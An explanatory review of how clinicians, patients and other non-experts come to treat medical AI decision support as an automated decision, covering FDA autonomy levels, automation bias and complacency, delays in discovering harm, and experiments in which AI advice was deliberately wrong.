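# When non-experts treat medical AI decision support as an automated decision, and why the harm is found late

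## Decision support, automated decisions and non-expert users

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from the records, scans or heart tracings of past patients and applies them to new patients. It may mark a suspected tumour on a mammogram, measure how well the heart pumps, or warn that a patient on a ward may be developing sepsis. Most of these products reach hospitals as decision support, which means a person should weigh the software's output before deciding. That person is the safeguard, because a doctor or nurse who looks at the same patient can notice when the software is wrong and disregard its advice.

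Decision support works only if the person using it can check the output and does so. Patients, clinicians working outside their own specialty and staff without clinical training often cannot check it. When they act on the output anyway, the result is an automated decision, one that follows the software's output without a person's independent judgement. Some products make automated decisions by design. Others come to do so because of how people use them, and the resulting errors may go unnoticed for months or years. The central question is how the role a regulator approved becomes a different one in daily use, and why the people involved find out late.

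### Three levels of autonomy

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices, including software, may go on sale in the US. In *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making*, Lyell, Coiera and colleagues (2021) examined 49 devices that the FDA had approved by February 2020 and that used machine learning, a technique for learning patterns from data. They classified the devices by how much of the task each performs on its own. In a talk titled *AI technologies and their application in health care settings*, Magrabi (2022), who co-authored the study, expressed this classification as two questions: can the user verify the AI, and can the user rely or act on it?

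| Level | What the software supplies | What the user does | Devices | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | A finding or a proposed decision | Confirms or rejects it and makes the final decision | 23 | Cardiologs, which identifies abnormal heart rhythms |
| Autonomous information | A measurement or other new information | Uses it as one input to a decision | 12 | AI-Rad, which measures lung volume and lung lesions |
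| Autonomous decision | The decision on the device's own task | Acts on it | 14 | IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina |

The written limits on assistive use are strict, as in the wording Magrabi quoted for Cardiologs: "Clinicians must not use the [AI] generated output as the primary interpretation." With IDx-DR, by contrast, a clinic without an eye specialist can refer a patient based on the result.

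The word "autonomous" can mislead because it describes only the device's own task, which may be narrow. The autonomous-decision group includes triage programs, which move a scan with a suspected stroke up the radiologist's reading list. These programs set the order of the list, but the radiologist still makes the diagnosis.

Lyell and colleagues also recorded how far each device goes from raw data to action. Four devices help to acquire information, 14 analyse it, 29 select a decision and two carry out an action. Across all four groups, only 14 devices are at the level where the user may act on the answer as it stands. So at least 15 of the 29 devices that select a decision give the user what looks like a finished answer, even though the decision formally belongs to the user. The actual role of these devices can change most easily, because the user only has to stop adding their own judgement.

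The proportions seem fairly stable. *Role of AI in clinical decision-making*, a later analysis in the MEDINFO 2025 proceedings, classed 52% of its devices as assistive, 27% as autonomous information and 21% as autonomous decision, compared with 47%, 24% and 29% in the 2021 study. The number of products has changed far more. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices by June 2026, with 335 new entries in 2025 compared with 18 in 2016. Each entry is one permission to market, so new versions of a product are counted again, and Alshahrani put the number of distinct devices at 1,195. The list does not show how many hospitals use any of them.

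About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging machines with AI inside them. Alshahrani noted that users may find this AI harder to see than a separate program. Someone who does not know that software has processed an image has no particular reason to check what it did.

### The approved role and the actual role

Software intended as decision support can be treated as an automated decision without any change to the software itself. One example is the stroke software discussed in the FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health care providers. A large vessel occlusion is a blockage in one of the main arteries of the brain and a common cause of stroke. The software analyses a brain scan and flags a suspected blockage so that an imaging physician reads that scan sooner. Scans without a flag still get a full reading,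 so the physician can still find a blockage that the software missed.

If an emergency doctor sees no flag and concludes that the patient has no blockage, the doctor has treated the absence of a flag as a diagnosis, even though the software works the same way as before. The FDA wrote that real-world use suggested providers might not know what the software was for, which could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. It reminded them that the software cannot rule out a blockage. It added that some products may not cover every artery in the brain, so a missing flag would give no information about the arteries they leave out.

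The FDA's letter is decent evidence that the misuse was real enough for a regulator to write to doctors about it. The FDA gave no count of such errors, so the letter doesn't show how common they were.

United States law rests on a similar assumption about the user. A 2016 law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which explains the law to manufacturers, one condition is that the software should enable a health care professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the professional is not intended to "rely primarily" on the recommendation. Unlike other laws' tests for an automated decision, this condition depends on the software's intended use. A professional who does not understand the basis, or has two minutes per patient, may still rely primarily on the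 recommendation.

A system can also play a smaller role in practice than the one it was approved for, when users ignore it altogether. Patients then lose any benefit the software offered, which matters but is a different problem from users following advice without checking it.

### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert user is someone who lacks the knowledge to check a particular output, whatever their other qualifications. A cardiologist who reads heart tracings every day is an expert user of rhythm software, but is a non-expert user of a program that classifies photographs of moles and can check its output little better than the patient can. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) call such a doctor a "non-task expert" in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*.

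Patients are the largest group and usually the least informed. They may understand neither the medicine nor the limits of the product. Someone with chest pain who reads "normal" on a home monitor for irregular heart rhythms may think the result also rules out a heart attack. This confusion appears in incident reports about consumer heart monitors.

Clinicians working outside their specialty can check a result better than other non-experts can. An emergency physician who gets the result "no fracture" at night, before a radiologist has seen the X-ray, can compare it with the patient's swollen wrist and may decide that the two do not fit. But emergency physicians often cannot reread the image as a radiologist would. Their check is useful but indirect, and it fails in patients whose symptoms are mild or ambiguous.

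Some telephone triage workers have no clinical training. They enter a caller's answers into a program that proposes an ambulance, an appointment or advice to stay at home. They cannot see or examine the caller. They can check that they typed the answers correctly, but they have little basis for judging whether the proposal suits the caller.

Specialists also receive outputs they cannot inspect. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, describe "black box" systems, whose predictions users cannot interpret and can judge only by the final outcome. This somewhat blurs the line between expert and non-expert, but a specialist can still form an opinion of the patient and compare it with the prediction, which a telephone worker or a patient often cannot do.

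### Automation bias and automation complacency

One reason people follow wrong advice is that they cannot check it. Research on automation describes two more reasons, which affect people who could have checked.

Automation bias means following a system's advice instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. For example, a doctor reads "no fracture" on the screen and sends the patient home without pressing on the tender spot or ordering a second view. Challen and colleagues report that the effect is said to be strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. If that is right, it is a safety concern, because a false all-clear is also the kind of error that prompts no further test.

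Automation complacency means checking a system less when it has usually been right. For example, a doctor may stop looking up drug interactions after a year in which the hospital's prescribing software has warned of every dangerous combination. If the software then misses one, the prescription goes through. According to Challen and colleagues, people are least likely to catch such errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues write in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* that the software should be an extra layer of defence, but at worst it replaces the clinician's own efforts to detect errors.

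The software gave wrong advice in the first example and no advice in the second. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues use this difference to separate automation bias, triggered by incorrect advice, from complacency, reflected in a failure to respond when advice is missing. Other researchers draw the boundary elsewhere. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) count errors of both omission and commission as results of automation bias, and conclude that bias and complacency are overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part. The unflagged stroke scan shows why the boundary is hard to hold. A doctor may treat the missing flag as advice ("no blockage") or may have stopped looking at scans that have no flag, and an observer can't tell which happened.

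In practice, automation bias and complacency are easier to tell apart by when they occur. Automation bias can occur on the first day someone uses a system, whereas complacency develops only after a run of correct outputs.

Expertise does not protect against complacency or automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the empirical studies and found both in naive and expert participants. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. These findings are a reason to expect less of any safeguard that consists mainly of a label telling clinicians to use their own judgement.

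An expert who shows automation bias fails to check output they could have checked, and a change in working conditions might bring the checking back. A patient at home, however, may have no other evidence to weigh. Following the output is then perhaps the most reasonable thing to do, and urging the patient to be more careful would not change the result.

### Four dates of discovery delay

Discovery delay is the time from the start of a harmful effect to its recognition by someone able to act on it. *From model failure to system harm*, an article on AI safety in healthcare, arranges the evidence by where a risk becomes visible on the way from the model's behaviour to the patient's outcome. For discovery delay the matching question is when, and four dates help to answer it:

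- First use: the day people begin to use the system on real patients.
- Start of the effect: the day it begins to cause harm.
- First available signal: the day on which information that could reveal the harm first exists somewhere, whether or not anyone looks at it.
- Recognition: the day someone who can act on the harm understands that it is happening.

In an invented case, a family practice starts using software in January 2023 to look for eye disease in photographs of the retina, and it sends home every patient with a clear result. In March 2024 the practice buys a new camera, and the software begins to miss disease in the new pictures. In September 2024 an eye doctor across town diagnoses advanced disease in a patient who had a clear result that spring. The doctor, who has never heard of the software, treats the patient. In January 2026 an auditor compares the practice's results with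 hospital diagnoses and sees the pattern. The discovery delay is 22 months, and a record of a missed case existed for the last 16 of them.

A long delay can arise between any two of the dates. Between first use and the start of the effect, everything may go well for years until the equipment or the patients change. Challen and colleagues give an example of each. An eye-scan system worked well on images from one machine but not on those from another, and a model for predicting acute kidney injury raised more false alarms as the condition became less common. This quiet period comes before the discovery delay but can lengthen it, because users learn to stop checking while things go well. If people misunderstand what a product is for, there may be no quiet period, and the harm may start on the first day.

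The time between the start of the effect and the first signal depends mostly on the disease. A missed stroke may become apparent within hours, while a missed early cancer or a slowly failing retina may cause no symptoms for years.

The length of the last interval depends on people and records. The evidence may be in another hospital's files, with a patient who blames bad luck, or in a handful of cases that each look like an ordinary missed diagnosis. Challen and colleagues give the example of an X-ray system with a fault in its training data that "will only become apparent after prolonged use". Even prolonged use reveals such a fault only if someone compares the results with the later diagnoses.

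## How a recommendation becomes the decision

Most software errors would do little harm if the user caught them in the few minutes between reading the output and treating the patient. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, a paper on medical ethics, gives the example of a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who consults an AI system about a patient with chest pain. Suppose the system reports a low risk of heart attack, and the doctor takes this to mean that the patient has nothing dangerous. She stops looking for other causes, sends the patient home and writes in the notes that she judged the risk to be low.

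She handed the decision to the software in a series of small steps, each easier than the alternative, without ever deciding to do so.

### From output to action

When a system reports "low risk", it gives the doctor little that she can check. She may not know which patients' data the developer used to train it, or for which patients it works badly. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical diabetes program that is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and a doctor who uses it without knowing this.

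Showing the reasons for an output has limited benefit. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that explanations made users think for longer when they disagreed with the software, but it also cites evidence that explanations can give a false impression of rigour and make users less vigilant. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) gave 16 clinicians a system that let them explore the data behind each prediction. Senior clinicians explored the data more than junior clinicians did and used it to challenge the system's reasoning, while junior clinicians used the system to organise their own analysis. The study is too small to be conclusive, but it makes sense that inspecting an output is most useful to someone who already knows what a mistake would look like.

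The doctor then treats the output as the answer to a wider question than the one the software addressed. For example, a doctor may take a low risk of heart attack to mean "safe to go home", although a clot in the lung or a tear in the aorta can also cause chest pain. The best evidence for this kind of mistake comes from computer-aided detection, an older type of software that marks areas of a mammogram for the reader to examine. The marks show where to look, and the reader is supposed to decide whether the area is cancer. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, analysed 5,839 reports that 50 readers had written on 59 cancer cases, with and without the marks. Readers were more likely to call a lesion malignant when the software had marked it, including many lesions that they had already considered without the software. They were less likely to detect an unmarked cancer,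 or to consider it malignant, than when they read without the software.

So the readers were using a detection aid to make a diagnosis. The product's label warned them not to dismiss a finding because the device had not marked it, but the warning works only if readers notice when they are doing this. Other researchers observed one reader who did notice, and who said of a doubtful case that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go".

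An uncertain reader, with an ambiguous shadow and no other evidence, will use whatever is on the screen. Alberdi and colleagues also conjecture that a reader who knows the marks are coming may class a doubtful case as "probably no recall" for now, expecting the software to mark it if it matters. If no mark appears, the provisional answer stands. The missing mark has then settled the case, even though the reader followed the prescribed order and never changed a decision because of the software.

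Doctors tend to stop looking for other evidence once a recommendation seems to answer the question. A heavy workload and a record of reliable software both make this more likely, just as they favour complacency. More accurate software can therefore leave clinicians less able to catch the errors that remain, according to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. A good record may also stop reflecting how the software currently performs. The radiologist Paola Clauser warned in an editorial that even experienced readers used to good performance might overlook a change after an update to the software or the mammography machine (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

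Eye tracking offers some evidence that readers search images less when they have AI support. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten UK breast-screening readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. On cancers that the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze on the image 0.47 times a second without AI and 0.44 times with it. That difference is small, but the median share of these cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%. Less searching is probably only part of the explanation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people open the information that would expose the error and still make it.

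Software that writes fluent prose may make this worse. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that people put less effort into thinking of an alternative when they are given a coherent written recommendation. The idea is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested it directly.

Acting on the output is often the easiest thing the software allows. Lawton and colleagues point out that the usual design gives clinicians two options: accept the recommendation or replace it with their own decision. Preset choices can make accepting even easier. If the discharge form opens with "low risk, discharge" already selected, agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing means finding another option and perhaps typing a reason. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study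 in cancer care, a few participants had seen colleagues over-rely on AI, in some cases because it was so easy to click and move on.

A clinician who accepts a wrong recommendation may treat a patient unnecessarily. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

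Finally, the doctor records the decision as her own, which it formally is. Lawton and colleagues note that guidance in the English health service requires a health professional to make the final decision and says the professional may be legally accountable for it. They call the clinician a "liability sink", someone who absorbs the blame for advice they could not properly assess.

Liability may make some doctors check more carefully, but Lawton and colleagues think that many might simply turn the software off. A doctor who overrides the software and turns out to be wrong has also left a record of rejecting correct advice, and may have to explain why. Doctors are not asked to explain agreeing with the software. It is uncertain how strongly this affects behaviour, because Lawton and colleagues make a legal and clinical argument and did not measure what doctors do.

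### Why an all-clear is especially risky

When software marks a suspicious spot, the reader can look at the spot and disagree. To check an all-clear, the reader has to search the whole image, which is the work the software seemed to have made unnecessary.

Taib and colleagues' results fit this account. The AI's false alarms did not reduce readers' accuracy the way its missed cancers did. Readers correctly cleared a median of 39% of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, compared with 21% when they read the same cases without AI.

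Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, use the term "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as positive evidence that the patient is safe. They argue that it grows as people come to trust the system, because a missing alert seems like stronger evidence when the detector seems more reliable. They also argue that it leaves almost no trace. A false alarm that a doctor acts on is in the software's log, but when the software and the doctor both miss a tumour, the incident record shows only the doctor's mistake.

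In Karraz and Shahin's thought experiment, a hospital uses software that finds 95% of lung nodules, and radiologists must write down their own assessment before they see anything the software has flagged. This protects against false alarms but doesn't help with the 5% of nodules the software misses, because the rule applies only when a flag appears. Karraz and Shahin conclude that safeguards of this kind can't work when the software flags nothing. That seems too strong. A hospital could require an independent reading of every scan before showing any result, flagged or not, although the software would then save radiologists much less time. Karraz and Shahin have not tested the concept they propose.

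### How much a human check adds

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, borrowed a method from reliability engineering to calculate how often a person and a machine go wrong together. They split the person's errors into those made when the machine was right and those made when it was wrong. For a yes-or-no decision, this gives

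E = e·w + (1 − e)(1 − r)

where E is the share of cases in which the final decision is wrong, e is the system's error rate, w is the acceptance of wrong advice and r is the acceptance of right advice. The first part, e·w, covers wrong outputs that the user followed. The second part covers right outputs that the user overrode. Nothing else is needed because there are only two possible answers, so overriding a wrong output always produces the right decision and overriding a right one always produces the wrong decision.

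In an invented example, a system assesses 1,000 patients and is wrong in 10% of cases (e = 0.10), so 100 outputs are wrong and 900 are right.

| Who decides | w | r | Wrong outputs followed | Right outputs overridden | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who checks | 0.40 | 0.95 | 40 | 45 | 85 (8.5%) |
| Non-expert who defers | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95 | 18 | 113 (11.3%) |
| System alone | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 (10%) |

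The expert improves on the system only slightly, correcting 60 errors but introducing 45 new ones. Both arrangements nominally include a human check, but the non-expert corrects five errors and introduces 18, leaving patients slightly worse off than with the system alone.

Measured figures can be high, although a value of 0.95 for w may look extreme. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

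A human check reduces errors only if the user overrides more wrong outputs than right ones, or e(1 − w) > (1 − e)(1 − r). In the example, nine outputs are right for every wrong one, so a user who overrides 2% of the right outputs must also override more than 18% of the wrong ones to reduce errors.

Strigini and colleagues also define an index, t, for how closely the user's success follows the system's. It equals the user's error rate when the system is wrong minus their error rate when it is right, or w − (1 − r) in the notation used here. The expert scores 0.35 and the non-expert 0.93. At t = 1, the final decision is right exactly when the system is right, as it would be if the system decided alone.

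However, a high t does not prove that the user is deferring. The same cases may be difficult for both the user and the machine, so the user may make the same mistakes as the machine without being influenced by it. When Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed a UK trial of computer-aided detection, they found that the errors of readers and software were strongly correlated. This undermines a common argument for decision support, that the software will catch what the reader misses. If a doctor misses 20% of cancers and a program misses 10%, together they would miss only 2% if their misses were independent and the doctor searched just as hard with the program as without it.

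A machine's average miss rate can mislead for a related reason: what matters most is how often the machine fails on the cases where the user depends on it. Strigini and colleagues give an example, with made-up but realistic numbers, in which 90% of cancers are easy and 10% are difficult. When the machine misses a cancer, the reader still catches it 82% of the time if it is easy, but only 10% of the time if it is difficult. Reader and machine together miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the machine's misses tenfold on the easy cases lowers this only to 18.7%, whereas the same improvement on the rarer difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%.

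### When deferring is reasonable

Following the software may be sensible when the system is better than the user. If the non-expert in the example would be wrong in 200 of the 1,000 cases without software, deferring to it reduces that to 113. When a system is very accurate, even the expert's check can add more errors than it removes. If the system were wrong in only 2% of cases and the expert kept the same habits, the expert's final decisions would be wrong in 5.7% of cases.

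Trusting an all-clear can be rational too. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) make this point in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, about software that marks a great many healthy mammograms. As a rough example, suppose that 80 of 10,000 women have cancer, and that the software marks 90% of the cancers and 73% of the healthy mammograms. These percentages are close to ones reported for the software in the UK trial. A woman with a marked mammogram then has about a 10 in 1,000 chance of cancer, barely above the 8 in 1,000 for all the women. Without a mark, her chance falls to about 3 in 1,000. The absence of a mark is therefore more informative than a mark, and a reader who relaxes when an image is unmarked has understood the software quite well. But the unmarked images include the eight cancers that the software missed.

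Deferring can therefore reduce the total number of errors and still create new ones. The non-expert in the earlier example went from 200 errors to 113. Suppose that they would have been right without the system in 60 of its 100 wrong cases, and that they override its output only when they disagree strongly enough. They then keep the right answer in five of those 60 cases and give it up in the other 55. The system also corrects 142 decisions that the non-expert would have got wrong, so there are 87 fewer errors overall, which is a real benefit. But 55 patients receive a wrong decision that they would not have received without the software, and someone who looks only at the total will miss this.

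Studies of mammography have found that AI can either improve or worsen radiologists' performance. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* discusses the results of Taib and colleagues alongside a study published a week later, in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. The findings are compatible because Taib and colleagues deliberately filled their test set with AI errors, while a detection rate across many patients also includes cases the AI got right.

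The UK trial shows how both effects can occur within one group of readers. Fifty readers examined 180 cases with and without computer-aided detection. On average, the software made no significant difference to how many cancers they recalled or how many healthy women they cleared. But when Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that the software tended to help the less sensitive readers with the easier cancers and make the more sensitive readers worse at the difficult ones. Their analysis was exploratory, so the size of each effect is uncertain. If the pattern is right, the more sensitive readers missed some cancers with the software that they would have found without it.

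## Experiments in which the system gives wrong advice

In ordinary practice, nobody knows what a doctor would have decided without the software. Researchers can find out by choosing cases with known answers, deciding which ones the system will get wrong, and comparing people's decisions with and without the wrong advice.

Most of these experiments report how far accuracy falls, which is not always the same as how often people accept wrong advice. People who write their own diagnosis can make a different mistake from the system's, which lowers accuracy even though they didn't accept its advice. People who were already wrong can follow the system without losing any accuracy.

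### Laypeople and physicians judging skin images

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. *Nature Medicine* published the study on August 4, 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department, Columbia University's DBMI.

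Each participant judged 12 photographs, once with AI advice and once without. The advice came from a real model, but the researchers selected the photographs so that everyone saw ten right answers and two wrong ones. Average accuracy was 69.7% without the AI and 75.8% with it.

One group saw only the model's answer and its confidence. Other groups saw a heat map of the image areas that influenced the answer, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

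| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most damage when it was wrong. They rarely described features that were absent from the image. In one case the AI classified a harmless but irregular mole as a melanoma, and the written explanation was that its two halves did not match. Irregular moles do look like that, so a layperson would have had little reason to object.

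Participants gained overall because the AI was right five times out of six. On these figures, the gains and losses from advice with a written explanation would cancel out if the AI were right about 61% of the time, assuming people responded the same way to a worse system. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi making much the same point, that a wrong answer hurt more than a right one helped and the team had simply trained a very good model.

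In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians gave up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of conditions such as Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases, and its advice raised that figure by 21.5 percentage points. On the images that the AI got wrong, their accuracy barely changed. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own training and resisted the AI's errors.

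That conclusion seems stronger than the evidence for it. If the physicians did about as well on those images as on the rest, their accuracy could fall by at most 11.5 points, so it could not have fallen by 21 points as the laypeople's did. Accuracy also doesn't capture every case of deference. If a patient has Lyme disease and a physician changes a diagnosis of "ringworm" to the AI's "eczema", the physician has followed wrong advice, but the score stays the same because both answers are wrong.

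The team also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. This was a fairer test of expertise because the images were equally difficult for both groups. The team called participants "deferential" if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. More students than physicians met this definition.

But the definition also counts people as deferential when they just don't know the answer. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get two or three images in a row wrong about 70% to 78% of the time, and would count as deferential if those were the images the AI got wrong. If the students knew less dermatology, that alone could produce part of the gap. The same problem affects another finding, that deferential laypeople were less accurate than others before they saw any advice (65.8% compared with 72.5%).

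### Physicians who followed wrong advice

Other experiments have found large losses of accuracy among doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

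Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. The physicians' preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% of cases with flawed ones.

These averages include the three cases for which both groups received good advice. If the errors affected only the other three cases, preferred diagnoses were about 29 points less accurate on those. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the bad advice may have been larger.

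*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared specialists and non-specialists on the same eight chest X-rays. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong for two of the eight. People had written all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that the suggestions came from an AI system and others that they came from an experienced radiologist.

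The label did not significantly affect the participants' diagnoses, but the accuracy of the advice did. Radiologists performed about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. The groups differed more in repeated errors, with 42% of the non-radiologists and 28% of the radiologists giving the wrong diagnosis on both cases with wrong advice. Another 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the non-radiologists rejected the wrong advice both times.

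No physician in this experiment worked without advice, so the difference in performance between right and wrong advice combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. Some physicians would have missed the cases with wrong advice even if they had received no advice.

The radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI system, but they were no less likely to follow it. Clinicians' stated trust in a system may therefore be a poor guide to how they use it.

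A larger American study did include a baseline. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* reports that about 450 doctors, nurses and physician assistants assessed hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous inability to breathe well enough. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Their accuracy was 73% on their own and 2.9 points higher with a sound AI model. With a deliberately biased model, it was 61.7%, which is 11.3 points below the baseline. One of the biases was a tendency to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients.

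### Why the findings on expertise conflict

Some of the conflict arises because "expert" can mean expert compared with the public or expert at the task. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study were experts in the first sense, but few could name the skin conditions in the photographs, so they were non-expert users of that output. The radiologists reading chest X-rays were much closer to being experts at the task, and many of them still accepted wrong advice.

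The difficulty of the task also limits how much harm an experiment can detect. People who would nearly always be wrong have few correct answers to lose, and people who find a case very easy will probably notice the error. Wrong advice can do the most measurable harm in cases that users would often get right but aren't sure about. The patients with respiratory failure were such cases, as were the moles that laypeople judged correctly about 70% of the time.

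Experiments also differ in whether people commit to an answer before they see the system's. Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches by asking some participants to decide first and showing others the AI's answer from the start. Seeing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential laypeople by an average of 8.4 points, although this was not statistically significant after adjustment. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share rose by 19 points. After both rounds of decisions, final accuracy was about the same in the two groups. Participants who saw the AI's answer first made their final decision with it hidden, so reconsidering the case may have corrected some of the errors caused by seeing it.

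Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually review a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice. In their experiment, physicians saw the advice together with the X-ray, which may have led them to look for features that fitted the advice. Deciding first does not fully protect against wrong advice. In Taib and colleagues' study, breast-screening readers had first read the same mammograms without AI, but with AI they still missed more of the cancers that the AI missed.

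The plausibility of the error also matters. In the chest X-ray experiment, wrong advice did particular damage in two cases where the abnormality was in a place physicians often overlook, behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. Advice that omits an abnormality there matches what a hurried reader would see anyway. Xu and colleagues found that people did better than the AI on some images with unusual symptoms or unexpected features, where the model's mistakes were perhaps easier to notice. Experiments that use a model's natural errors may therefore give different results from those in which researchers write convincing errors.

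Doctors can also give AI too little weight. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) reports a survey of 372 Danish primary care physicians about written cases of possible urinary tract infection. The researchers gave each physician a test result, presented either as an AI prediction or as a dipstick test, a familiar urine test. Both were equally accurate, but physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI. About a third largely ignored it.

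This is good evidence against the idea that doctors generally defer to AI. It doesn't show that they would catch its mistakes, because someone who discounts all AI advice also discounts the correct advice. Nor did the scepticism lead to more cautious treatment, as the AI signal increased antibiotic prescribing overall. Physicians who did use the AI treated positive and negative results as equally informative, although they were not. When they saw the AI's result alongside another result that added no new information, they counted the same evidence twice.

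Together, the experiments suggest that expertise lowers the share of people who follow wrong advice, but that a substantial share of experts still follow it. The chest X-ray study is the best evidence for this because its specialists and non-specialists saw the same cases. However, each person saw only two misleading cases, which is too few to reliably identify which individual doctors are at risk.

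### Explanations

An explanation can help users tell good advice from bad only if explanations of wrong answers look worse than explanations of right ones, but an LLM can write a fluent argument for either.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested this with 257 medical students in China. Each student read 15 cases and chose among five drugs by dividing 100 percentage points between them, first without advice and then after seeing a recommendation from GPT-4o, an LLM. Accuracy was the percentage a student placed on the correct drug. GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time, while the students averaged 61.7% on a separate test of similar questions. About half of the students received an explanation with each recommendation.

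Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. Because the advice was right nearly three-quarters of the time, explanations raised accuracy by 3.3 points on average.

The researchers also calculated how reliable the students seemed to think the AI was. Suppose that the AI recommends the correct drug with probability μ, and that its errors fall equally on the four other drugs. If a student initially gives a drug probability p and the AI then recommends it, the student should raise that probability to

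pμ / [pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4]

For example, a student who is 30% confident in an answer should become 82% confident if an AI that is right 73% of the time recommends it. A student who becomes 90% confident has treated the AI as if it were right 84% of the time.

With explanations, students treated the AI as if it were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues call both figures over-reliance. This may be a little harsh, since an explanation can legitimately make a student more confident by reminding them of a medical fact. The students also seem to have detected some of the errors, since the figure was lower for wrong advice. But explanations made them more certain of their answers even when the AI was wrong, whereas a safeguard should make them less certain in those cases.

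Adding percentages to the advice did not stop explanations from misleading students. Some students saw a single recommended drug, while others saw two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 3.1 points for students shown one drug and 6.6 points for those shown two. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the percentages create doubt, which a persuasive explanation then resolves in favor of the wrong answer.

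Their results for different kinds of students seem to contradict those of Xu and colleagues. The more competent students who were appropriately unsure of their answers lost 12.4 points because of explanations when the AI was wrong. Less competent, overconfident students benefited most overall. One reason may be that a competent but hesitant student has already put considerable weight on the right drug and can be talked out of it. The analysis was exploratory, and all the participants were students, so it is weak evidence about experienced doctors.

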